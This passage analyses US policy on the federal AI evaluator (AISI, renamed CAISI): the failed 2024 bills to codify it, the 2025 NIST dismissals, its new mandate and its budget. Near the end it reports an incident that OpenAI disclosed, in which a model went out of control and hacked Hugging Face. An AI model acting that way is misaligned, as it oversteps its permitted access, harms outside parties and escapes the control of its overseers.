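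The letter did not mention the coming election, but ARI spokesman Chris MacKenzie told TechCrunch, in a story reposted by the blog mesazona (2024), that a president who repealed Biden's AI order "would dismantle the AISI". Trump had promised to repeal it, and MacKenzie said a statute would preserve the institute "regardless of who's in the White House". MeriTalk also treated the order as AISI's legal basis. Both overstated the effect of a repeal, since AISI's future depended on the Commerce Secretary rather than on the order.

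The supporters argued mostly for American leadership, certainty and a voice for companies. None of these goals requires an evaluator that can publish findings its superiors dislike, and the supporters did not ask for one in their letters.

### The case against

On the day of the Senate Commerce Committee's vote, Cruz made his main argument in an opening statement, which the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He warned of a "European model of government technocrats micro-managing AI businesses and industry". Some AI companies, he said, exaggerate the danger of their own products, "systematically place former employees inside the government" to write the rules, and then applaud the result. He called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry comes to control the officials who oversee it. He argued that large companies would gain protection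 from competitors and that innovation would move to China.

Cruz also objected to AISI's origins. According to MeriTalk, he said the bill takes the powers Biden gave NIST and "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials". In his view, Biden's order had put NIST in charge of guiding other agencies toward standards "by which to regulate AI".

The text of the bill gives little support to the fear of direct regulation, because the institute could not require a company to do anything. But a regulator or legislature can later make voluntary standards binding, so the concern had some basis. The complaint about capture did too, because AISI's first director had come from the Biden White House, AI companies belonged to its consortium, and the largest of them were lobbying for the bill.

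Striking the institute from the bill would not have solved either problem, because AISI would still have existed in the same form. A statute could have required technical qualifications for the director or barred conflicts of interest. Cruz's amendment on fellows was a step in that direction, but none of the adopted amendments set such rules for the director.

### Why neither bill passed

The Senate Commerce Committee had to reschedule its meeting on AI bills several times, Axios reported, and it voted on the Senate bill only days before the August recess, with an election approaching. Cruz then said he would oppose the AI bills on the floor unless their sponsors amended them, according to FGS Global (2024).

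One senator's opposition matters most when time is short. The Senate passes many minor bills by unanimous consent, which a single objection prevents. Senators can tell their leaders in advance that they will object, which is called a hold. Leaders can overcome an objection by using several days of floor time, but they rarely do for a bill of this size at the end of a session. Axios described Cruz as one of a few Republican "hold-outs" but did not report a formal hold.

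The sponsors' best remaining chance was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress almost always passes it, and members often attach unrelated measures to it. After the November election, Republicans and Democrats in both chambers were still hopeful, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Schumer were negotiating a package of AI measures, but the defense bill's final text, released on December 7, didn't include it. The text did include an AI Security Center within the National Security Agency, Axios reported, so Congress was willing to put an AI office into law when it served defense.

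Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, saying that after the election they had abandoned more than a year of work. Schumer led the opposing party, but Axios also reported that Cruz and a few other Republicans had kept AI bills out of must-pass legislation. The election had given them a reason to wait, because Republicans would control the Senate from January, Cruz would chair the Commerce Committee, and the incoming president had promised to repeal the order that Cruz associated with AISI.

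The House never voted on its own bill, most likely because its leaders saw little point in a separate vote while they were negotiating a joint package, which then collapsed. Cruz's opposition does not explain the lack of a vote. Republicans controlled the House, and two of the bill's four original sponsors were Republicans.

On December 18, Congress passed the defense bill, which contained the first and probably only AI provisions enacted in that two-year term, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). The same day, Cantwell reported S. 4178 to the full Senate, almost five months after her committee's vote, and the Congressional Budget Office delivered its cost estimate for the House bill, published as *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 both expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

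The House's bipartisan AI task force released its final report in the same week, in the last days of that Congress, so its recommendations could only guide the next one. MeriTalk, without quoting the report, describes Obernolte's 2026 plan to codify the evaluator as building on those recommendations. Young told Axios he would reintroduce the Senate bill and was "happy to call it something else". He and Cantwell reintroduced it in February 2026, MeriTalk reported.

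### What a statute would have changed in January 2025

Either bill would have made the evaluator harder to abolish. In Selin's terms, it would have changed from a bureau that a department creates for itself to one that a statute requires. Under the Senate bill, the Commerce Secretary could not have closed or officially renamed AISI without Congress. The House bill was weaker because it required a center only if appropriations were available.

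Neither bill would have set the evaluator's priorities. The Senate bill's list of functions was broad enough that NIST's director could have assigned most of the staff to content labels or standards and only a few to testing advanced models. The House bill left even the evaluations optional. Both bills relied on information that companies chose to share, so the evaluator would still have needed the companies' consent to test unreleased models.

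The bills would have had almost no effect on funding. The House bill authorized $10 million but did not appropriate it, and AISI could already receive up to that amount. The bill's yearly budget report would at least have shown Congress what NIST was spending on the center.

The bills would have helped NIST recruit staff. The Senate bill would have let it hire more technical experts, and the House bill would have let it hire them for two more years. Neither bill addressed dismissal, so staff on probation would have had as little protection as before.

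Neither bill gave the director a fixed term, required technical qualifications or limited the reasons for removal. The House bill would have made the under secretary or a designee the director, which would have let one official both run the center and supervise it. Under the Senate's final text, the evaluator's superiors would have continued to choose the director.

The two bills differed most on publication. Under S. 4178, a company could label what it gave AISI as confidential, and only the company and AISI could then see it. Read literally, this would have kept the material from the Commerce Secretary and the White House as well as the public. NIST's director could release information from it only in combined form, with identifying details removed, which would have made it hard to publish a report on a named company's unreleased model.

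Of the two bills, only H.R. 9497 had a clause directed at interference with findings. It would have required the under secretary to ensure that the center followed federal scientific integrity policies, which are meant to prevent officials from suppressing or distorting research. Employees, outside researchers and members of the public could have reported violations anonymously. The clause did not create a right to publish, and the under secretary responsible for enforcing it would also have run the center or chosen its director.

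## The job cuts of early 2025

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump repealed Biden's AI order, one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda revoked by the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The repeal ended Biden's instructions to agencies, including the one to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models. It did not affect the laws behind NIST's AI work, because Trump's order preserved "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". So AISI could stay open, and keep testing models under its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, for as long as the Commerce Department wanted it to.

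Trump also ordered a review that could have led to AISI's closure. On January 23, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and identify anything that might conflict with a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate". Officials could argue under this standard either that AISI's tests helped American companies find security flaws or that testing slowed those companies down.

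A separate review covered Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due by March 6. According to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025), the review would include a document that made AISI the government's "primary" contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. Rescinding that document would not have closed AISI, but other agencies would have had less reason to leave model testing to AISI.

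### An office without a director

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, left on February 5, a year after her appointment. Dastin reported for Reuters that the new administration's plans for AISI were unclear. Kelly wrote on LinkedIn that she was confident its future was "bright".

NIST had no permanent director either. Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private standards organization, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). So as the job cuts approached, neither AISI nor NIST had a permanent head to argue its case, whether inside NIST or to the Commerce Secretary.

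The administration sent mixed signals. It left AISI's staff out of its delegation to the February AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation of AI. But Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing. Meyer quotes him calling NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and supporting a "light-touch" approach in which the United States sets standards that other countries follow.

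### The forecast of February 19

Trump had frozen federal hiring on his first day. On January 28 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) offered federal employees a "deferred resignation", according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. Those who agreed to quit would receive full pay until September 30, or until the end of the year if they were eligible to retire. Agencies then began dismissing probationary employees.

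On February 19, Axios reported in *Scoop* that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, or about 15% of its roughly 3,400 employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers, as well as staff from two offices that NIST had set up under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Those offices would lose 57% of the staff working on semiconductor manufacturing subsidies and 67% of those working on semiconductor research. Axios wrote that the cuts meant AISI "is gutted", but gave no figure for AISI's losses.

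Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was less definite. Its sources expected NIST to dismiss "as many as roughly 500" people. Some staff had already received verbal notice, but officials had not settled the final number, and AISI "could also face cuts".

Later accounts did not clearly separate the total for NIST from the losses expected at AISI. The Hill wrote that the layoffs could affect up to 500 people "in the AISI or Chips for America", although the figure of 497 covered all of NIST. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) wrote of firing "hundreds of AI experts" and compared the 500 with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. AISI could have accounted for only a small part of the total, because its share of NIST's budget would have paid for about 30 people.

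### Why a new office is exposed

Dismissing probationary staff removes the most recent hires, so it can shrink a new office far more than an old one. Suppose an old laboratory and a new office at NIST each have 30 employees, and probation lasts one year. The laboratory replaces two people in a typical year, so two are on probation. The new office hired 27 of its people within the past year, and the other three transferred from elsewhere in NIST after completing probation. If NIST dismisses everyone on probation, the laboratory keeps 28 people and the new office keeps three.

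A hiring freeze makes the difference worse. If two more people leave the laboratory the next year, it still has 26 and can continue most of its work. The new office can't replace the 27 people it lost, and the three who remain probably can't do its job.

The forecast for NIST followed the same pattern. The office handling manufacturing subsidies had about 140 employees, so losing 57% of them would mean about 80 dismissals. That leaves about 417 dismissals among NIST's other 3,260 or so employees, or 13%. The older laboratories would have lost an even smaller share of their staff, because the 417 also included people from the semiconductor research office and presumably from AISI.

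Most of AISI's staff were still on probation, according to Meyer, though many were experienced. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risks had only recently left the private sector.

These employees would have had little chance of getting their jobs back by appealing to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. In *Agency's Opposition to Appellant's Amended Motion for Class Certification* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce's lawyers explained that probationary employees in the ordinary civil service could appeal on only three grounds: discrimination over marital status, discrimination over party affiliation, or a failure to follow the procedures for dismissals based on events before their appointment.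 Employees in their trial period in the "excepted service", which is outside the usual hiring rules, had no similar right.

A new administration can therefore empty an office created late in its predecessor's term without singling out the office or giving a reason related to its work. This risk declines as staff complete their probation.

### What happened on March 3

The forecast began to look doubtful within days. On February 27, Axios reported that NIST might spare people on "the technical side", including AISI's employees, all of whom had technical expertise. AISI was still working on the national security risks of advanced models, and no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. Three Republican senators, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, had opposed gutting NIST.

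On March 3, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number forecast. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same two numbers.

If both of Axios's reports about technical staff are right, NIST dismissed nobody from AISI that day. The evidence for this is indirect because it combines two statements from unnamed sources, but it is much better than the evidence that AISI was gutted.

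Accounts of the cuts at the CHIPS offices differ more. *US CHIPS Act office lays off about a third of its staff* (Freifeld, Shepardson and Alper, 2025) reported that about 40 people in the subsidy office lost their jobs on March 3. They received emails at about 2 p.m. and had to be out by 4 p.m. Another 20 or so had left the week before through deferred resignation. SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025), citing Reuters, put the combined loss at 60 of 140 employees.

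These figures fit together, since 40 is a third of the 120 who remained after the resignations, and 60 is 43% of the original 140. According to Nextgov, a dismissed employee told the news site GovExec that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone, but this doesn't fit the other figures. If about 40 of the 42 dismissals came from the subsidy office, the semiconductor research office lost almost nobody, although Axios had expected it to lose two-thirds of its staff.

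The decision formally belonged to the Commerce Department. A federal judge in California had just ruled that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to dismiss people, and OPM revised its guidance soon afterward to say it was not requiring dismissals. Leaders of the department's subsidy office had met Lutnick to argue against the dismissals, according to Quartz, which cited Bloomberg, but their probationary staff lost their jobs anyway.

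The department did not explain why it spared technical staff. The senators' objections or Lutnick's regard for NIST's AI work may have helped. But no law required the exception, and the department could have dismissed AISI's probationary staff the same afternoon.

### Reinstatement, mostly on paper

On March 6, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over the mass dismissals. A week later, Judge James Bredar in Maryland ordered 18 agencies, including Commerce, to reinstate their probationary staff. He found that the dismissals were really layoffs, which require advance notice, according to FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements* (2025). On March 17, Commerce told its dismissed employees that it was reinstating them, but it put them on paid leave instead of returning them to work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves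 to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025).

The reinstatements lasted less than a month. An appeals court suspended them on April 9, and Commerce restored the original dismissals the next day. In September the same court ruled that the states had no standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Maryland v. United States Department of Agriculture*.

A separate case that unions brought in California helped a few people. On September 12, Judge William Alsup ordered Commerce to change the effective date of the dismissals to April 9 or later. Anyone whose probation would have ended between the original dismissal and the new date had therefore completed it and gained the protections of a regular employee.

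Three people at NIST qualified. The agency offered them their jobs back in early December, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Agency's Response to March 3, 2026 Order Requiring Status Update* (2026). One returned to work on December 29, almost ten months after the dismissals, and the other two resigned. The offers included back pay. With a few weeks' less service, the three would have had almost no legal remedy.

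### The larger loss

Most of the people who left NIST in 2025 were not among those dismissed in March. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026), an analysis of OPM data for the American Institute of Physics, reports that more than 700 people left during the year and that NIST's workforce shrank by 17%. Only about 80 of those who left used the deferred resignation program, although the data may be incomplete. NIST completed no formal layoffs under the government's "reduction in force" rules.

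Even if the 700 include all 73 people dismissed in March, at least 550 must have left in other ways, such as ordinary resignation, retirement or the end of a fixed term. Pressure may have influenced some of these decisions. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had said of federal employees that "we want to put them in trauma", according to Eos. But the figures don't show how many people left because of pressure.

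NIST replaced few of the staff it lost. Under the hiring freeze, new employees made up no more than 2% of the workforce at any of the science agencies Zhang examined.

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory is well established, so a cut aimed at probationary staff would be expected to have little effect there. One of its programs checks the encryption products that federal agencies buy. David Hawes, who manages the program, said it had reduced its backlog "in spite of the loss" and would have done better with the people who left.

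The laboratory's losses also matter to the evaluator, which could have fewer colleagues to call on even if it kept all its own staff. In June 2025, when Lutnick announced that AISI would become CAISI, NIST (2025) said the center would stay in NIST and regularly work with the laboratory's AI programs.

The three sets of losses compare as follows:

| | Forecast on February 19 | Dismissed on March 3 | Other documented losses in 2025 |
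|---|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | 497 people | 73 | More than 700 departures in the year, probably including the dismissals |
| CHIPS offices | 57% of subsidy staff and 67% of research staff | 42 | About 20 deferred resignations in the subsidy office |
| AISI | "Gutted", with no number | None, as far as the reports show | The director's departure |

The figures for NIST are the best documented, because they come from government personnel data and a NIST official as well as from the press. The CHIPS figures come mainly from unnamed sources, though several outlets agree on them. The AISI figures are the weakest, because OPM's totals cover NIST as a whole and don't show how many of AISI's specialists resigned. Even five resignations would be a serious loss in an office of a few dozen people.

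### The reasons and the warnings

The government officially attributed the mass dismissals to performance. The Agriculture Department told employees in letters that "based on your performance" they had not shown that keeping them would serve the public interest, according to an order by the Merit Systems Protection Board (2025). Bredar rejected this explanation for the agencies in the Maryland case, including Commerce. The explanation also fits poorly with NIST's plan, reported in February, to dismiss all its probationary employees, since it is hard to believe that all of them had performed poorly.

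The administration also wanted a smaller federal workforce, and it did shrink NIST's, but the March dismissals contributed little. At NIST's average of about $316,000 per laboratory employee, the 73 jobs cost about $23 million a year, or 1.6% of NIST's fiscal 2024 budget. The department also had to pay the dismissed staff while they were on leave.

Some Republicans had a reason to support cuts at AISI in particular. A spokesman for Senator Ted Cruz told Axios that AISI rested on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'", and that Cruz supported Trump's efforts to refocus the government's work on AI. Frazier, who opposed the layoffs, described a related argument for them, that AI might progress faster without risk-averse officials. Frazier replied that NIST mostly carries out policies set by others in the administration, so dismissing its experts would not change those policies. If the March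 dismissals spared AISI, they did nothing to change its approach to AI. Lutnick later sought to do so by giving the office a new name and mandate.

The critics had expected far worse. In Meyer's article, Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, warned that the cuts would cost the government its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI, and that "the savings would be trivial". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Hill that talk of American leadership in AI from the administration was "almost like a Trojan horse", because the administration's actions would dismantle the funding and federal responsibility behind that mission.

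Green-Lowe was right about the savings. Closing AISI would have saved at most $10 million a year, or 0.7% of NIST's budget. The prediction that the government would lose its ability to test models did not come true, because it depended on mass dismissals at AISI that apparently never happened. The broader warnings about NIST have proved more accurate. It lost many skilled people, though mostly through departures the critics were not discussing in February.

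Frazier also worried that experts would avoid government jobs that now looked insecure. This is hard to test because NIST was barely recruiting during the hiring freeze. In December, NIST invited three people back and two declined, but that is a tiny sample, and they had already had nine months to find other work.

None of the reporting suggests that anyone used the threat of dismissal to change AISI's test results. But for 12 days AISI's staff had reason to think they were about to lose their jobs, and the officials who would decide whether to dismiss them were in the chain of command that received their findings. An employee in that position might well hesitate to report a result the department would dislike, even if nobody asked for a different one.

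## The renamed center and its budget, June 2025 to November 2026

On June 3, 2025, three months after the dismissals at NIST, the Department of Commerce's press release *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick acted "under the direction of President Trump" and needed no vote in Congress, because there was no statute to amend.

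### What Lutnick changed

Much of AISI's work survived. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with AI companies, test their models and write guidelines. It would also be the industry's main contact in the government for testing, a role AISI already had under one of Biden's memoranda. But Lutnick gave the work a different emphasis. CAISI was to:

- lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
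- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology, and help secure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

The list leaves out authenticating AI-generated content, one of the three jobs that Commerce gave AISI in 2023. Lutnick didn't define "demonstrable", but the word could also exclude risks that nobody has yet shown in a test.

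The last task conflicts with CAISI's testing role. If CAISI has to persuade other governments that American AI needs little regulation, it has a reason to play down results that those governments could cite to justify regulating it. When it tests Chinese models, it has a reason to emphasize such results.

Lutnick said that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". AISI's guidelines had been voluntary, so they had not legally limited anyone.

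Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for AISI, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He was right that testing would continue.

### More tasks from the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI many more tasks. IFP, the Institute for Progress, is a think tank that has asked Congress to give the center more money. In a 2026 analysis it sorted the tasks from the plan and from Lutnick's announcement into four groups:

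- **Expertise.** CAISI should bring leading AI researchers into government, run hackathons, and work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on making AI systems easier to interpret and control.
- **Evaluations and standards.** It should develop tests for dangerous capabilities, backdoors and resistance to attack, along with standards for matters such as secure government data centers.
- **Monitoring.** It should keep testing new American and foreign models, study how other countries use AI, and help set up a center through which banks, utilities and others would share warnings of AI-enabled attacks.
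- **Distribution.** It should share its findings across the government, represent the country in standards bodies, and help companies protect their AI technology from theft.

As IFP notes, the plan uses "should" rather than "shall", so none of this is legally binding. The plan also could not provide any money.

### Proposals and results, 2024 to 2027

While its list of tasks grew, the evaluator's appropriation stayed at about $10 million a year. The proposals for NIST as a whole varied far more (all figures in millions of dollars):

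| Fiscal year and stage | All of NIST | NIST's AI work | The evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | 1,460.0 | — | up to 10 |
| 2025, President's request | 1,498.5 | 50.0 | part of the 50.0 |
| 2025, enacted (full-year stopgap) | 1,157.0 | — | 10 |
| 2026, President's request | about 832 | — | — |
| 2026, House committee | about 1,280 | — | — |
| 2026, Senate committee | about 1,600 | — | — |
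| 2026, enacted | 1,847.1 | at least 55 | up to 10 |
| 2027, President's request | 853.9 | 73.0 | 27 |
| 2027, House committee | 1,299.8 | no sum in the bill | no sum in the bill |

Most of the changes in the enacted totals come from earmarks. Excluding earmarks, NIST received $1,157.0 million in both 2024 and 2025, and $1,183.9 million in 2026.

The administration had asked Congress to cut NIST's fiscal 2026 budget by $325 million, partly because, it said, the agency had funded "curricula that advance a radical climate agenda", according to MeriTalk. A House subcommittee instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million. The Senate committee proposed an increase of $447 million (Friedman, 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*).

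### A year on stopgap funding

The evaluator received $10 million under the stopgap for fiscal 2025, the same as in 2024 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget therefore stayed the same through the changes of president and name.

NIST could probably have given the evaluator more money, so the small budget was partly a choice by the evaluator's superiors. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows $81.0 million unspent in the agency's research account at the end of fiscal 2025, up from $51.2 million a year earlier. The $81.0 million is about eight times the evaluator's annual budget, and money in this account doesn't expire. However, NIST may already have promised much of it to other projects, and the appropriators limit how freely an agency can move money.

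### The 2026 act

The fiscal 2026 appropriations act, Public Law 119-74, passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ. Its explanatory statement set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work and a maximum of $10 million for CAISI.

NIST's own figures for that year are $56.0 million for AI, $1 million above the floor, and $11.0 million for CAISI, $1 million above the ceiling. CAISI's budget is part of the AI total, so the same extra million may explain both differences.

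### The request for 2027

In April 2026 the administration proposed a much larger budget for the center. NIST requested an additional $16.1 million to expand CAISI and add 34 positions, the only program increase in NIST's budget. As in 2024, the proposal to fund the evaluator came with proposed cuts to NIST's laboratories. Excluding AI, laboratory funding would fall by about $132 million, or 17%. Quantum science would drop from $90 million to $62 million, and biotechnology from $57.4 million to $38 million.

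Official documents give slightly different figures for CAISI's new budget. Gates and Szakal show it growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the charter for a July budget hearing, gives the new total as $27 million. The difference is $0.9 million for rising costs, which NIST's tables apply to all of its AI work, so $27 million is probably the better figure.

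According to the charter, about $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating the performance, vulnerabilities and threats of American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models and to "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Money for publishing would help the center, but whether a model protects American values is a political question, and an administration could use this part of the budget to reward the answers it prefers.

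NIST also wrote in its request that it would follow new grant guidance, which bars using federal money to publish research results unless a statute requires publication or an agency has approved it in advance. NIST presents this as a way to save money on academic journals. The restriction may never affect CAISI's own reports, but it could affect federally funded outside researchers whose work the center relies on.

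On April 21, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and CAISI, without naming a figure. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed a similar letter in 2024, but no leading AI developer signed this one.

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) followed on May 15. The committee rejected most of the administration's cuts to NIST, including a plan to end a $175 million program for small manufacturers. But it proposed only $725.4 million for the laboratories, $3.8 million less than the administration requested and $118.5 million less than they had in 2026. The bill's NIST section has no line for AI or CAISI, so any sum for the center would be in the accompanying text, as in 2026. If Congress adopts the House figures, money for any growth at CAISI will have to come from other laboratories.

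On November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text, marked as a draft in preparation for a vote. The summary in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* mentions AI only as one of several research fields that the bill supports at NIST and two other agencies. The Senate drafts keep funding for most civilian research close to 2026 levels, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

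Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, and a stopgap funds the government until December 11. Until Congress passes a regular appropriations act, CAISI's successor, CAISSI, has roughly its 2026 budget and cannot count on the requested increase. Congress passed a full-year stopgap in 2025 and could do so again.

### A grant or a loan

The evaluator's other source of money is the $10 million that the Technology Modernization Fund awarded AISI in July 2024. Congress created the fund in 2017 and added $1 billion in 2021, according to MeriTalk. GSA houses the fund, but this money also depends on the White House, because the federal chief information officer, who works in the White House budget office, chairs the fund's board.

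Accounts differ on whether NIST must repay the $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF). Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. IFP calls it a loan, as does Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. GSA called it an "investment" and announced no repayment terms. Agencies normally repay the fund, but since 2021 its board has let some repay only part of an award. "Loan" is therefore probably more accurate, though NIST could owe well below $10 million. Full repayment would equal about a year of the evaluator's funding from Congress.

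IFP and Transformer both report a fiscal 2026 budget of $15 million for CAISI. They add the $10 million appropriation to $5 million from the award, which they divide equally between fiscal 2025 and 2026. NIST's budget tables suggest the payments were less even. They show a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in 2025, probably part of the award, and none in 2026. The fund pays in installments, so NIST may have received more at other times. The $15 million is therefore an estimate, and it includes money from a one-time award.

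Stevens told FedScoop that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had asked for another $10 million for AISI in the previous budget round, but Congress did not provide it.

### Six times or eight times

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) has about six times the center's budget if the modernization award is counted, and about eight times if it is not. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six, using $15 million for the center. That implies a UK budget of a little under $90 million, which is more than eight times the center's $10 million appropriation. The higher ratio is the better comparison because it uses the funding that the center can expect to continue.

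The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. Its budget is almost six times as large, so it has more money per employee, perhaps nearly twice as much, for salaries, computing and outside research.

IFP estimates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on its evaluator to match the share of government spending that the UK devotes to its own. This looks too high, because it implies that the US budget is about ten times the UK's, while federal spending of roughly $7 trillion a year is only about four times British public spending. Using the lower ratio, the US would spend about $350 million, which is still more than 20 times CAISI's budget.

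The difference in resources may show in the results. Transformer reports that the safety information published by OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about quality, because companies choose what to include and CAISI may have reported problems privately. Transformer also writes that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

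### What the money buys

In fiscal 2026 NIST had 93 positions for all its AI work, enough for the equivalent of 82 full-time employees. That total is an upper limit on CAISI's regular positions, but NIST's budget does not give the center's own headcount. CAISI had about a fifth of NIST's AI funding.

IFP's cost model allows a rough estimate. It assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal costs. This gives about $350,000 per person. IFP then adds 10% for other overhead and, on top of that total, 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing. The full cost is about $454,000 per employee, close to the $472,000 per new position in NIST's 2027 request. At that rate:

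| Annual budget | What it represents | Employees | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 million | NIST's figure for 2026 | 24 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | With half the modernization award | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $27 million | The 2027 request | 59 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all assigned tasks | 185 | $5.7 million |

The center probably has between 24 and 33 employees on its own budget, plus any fellows and staff on loan whom other organizations pay. The 34 positions in the 2027 request could therefore double that number. IFP assumes the same salary for every employee, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers, who can earn more than the ordinary limit only under special hiring rules.

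In March 2026, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) listed four kinds of work for these people:

- automated tests of models' general abilities in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics;
- tests, coordinated with other agencies, of capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons;
- quick evaluations of leading Chinese models, including a report on whether DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government narratives;
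- tests of how well AI agents resist new kinds of attack.

Testing a model properly takes a lot of work. According to IFP, a model's score depends on the software around it, so testers have to try different setups to find out what the model can really do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it failed because of a flawed question or succeeded by trying every possible answer. The center has about 30 people for all four kinds of test, as well as guidelines, company agreements and international standards work, so it can assign only a few people to each.

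The center's budget seems to include little for secure facilities. Lutnick gave CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations, and IFP's cost breakdown has no separate item for secure rooms or networks. IFP expects the center to work with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to develop tests that involve weapons expertise. The Energy Department also has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, according to Transformer. The center therefore depends on other departments as well as its own for its most sensitive work.

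### How large it should be

Obernolte raised CAISI's size with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, at a House hearing on July 22, 2026. "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," Kratsios said, as FedScoop reported. He wanted it to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which is difficult because they can earn far more in the private sector. Obernolte said CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year". He cited an incident OpenAI had disclosed that week, in which one of its models went out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that makes machine-learning tools.

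Kratsios did not endorse the $100 million, which was consistent with the administration's request for $27 million. He was defending a budget that cut research elsewhere, and he said at the same hearing that federal research funding would fall overall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). In June, Obernolte had withdrawn an amendment to authorize $100 million, saying that it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what the center would need.

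IFP's analysis, although written to support a bigger budget, contains several arguments for a small office. Companies already test general abilities well, and much of the research on backdoors can happen outside government. Other agencies can help develop tests. A set of tests may run for years before it needs major changes, so the office might need a large engineering staff only at first. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for basic evaluations of critical risks and basic standards.

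The claim that tests last for years is the least convincing of these, because models have improved so quickly that many tests have become too easy within months. IFP says its $84 million estimate would let the center test more often and more thoroughly, but that total also pays for recruitment programs and standards diplomacy. Developing and running tests accounts for $38.3 million of staff costs in IFP's model, or about $50 million with overhead, contractors and computing. For someone who mainly wants an independent check on companies' claims, $50 million is a better target than $100 million.

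More money would not give the center more authority. Transformer points out that neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to the center. A larger staff could check more of what companies report about their models, but the same officials would control the center's budget.

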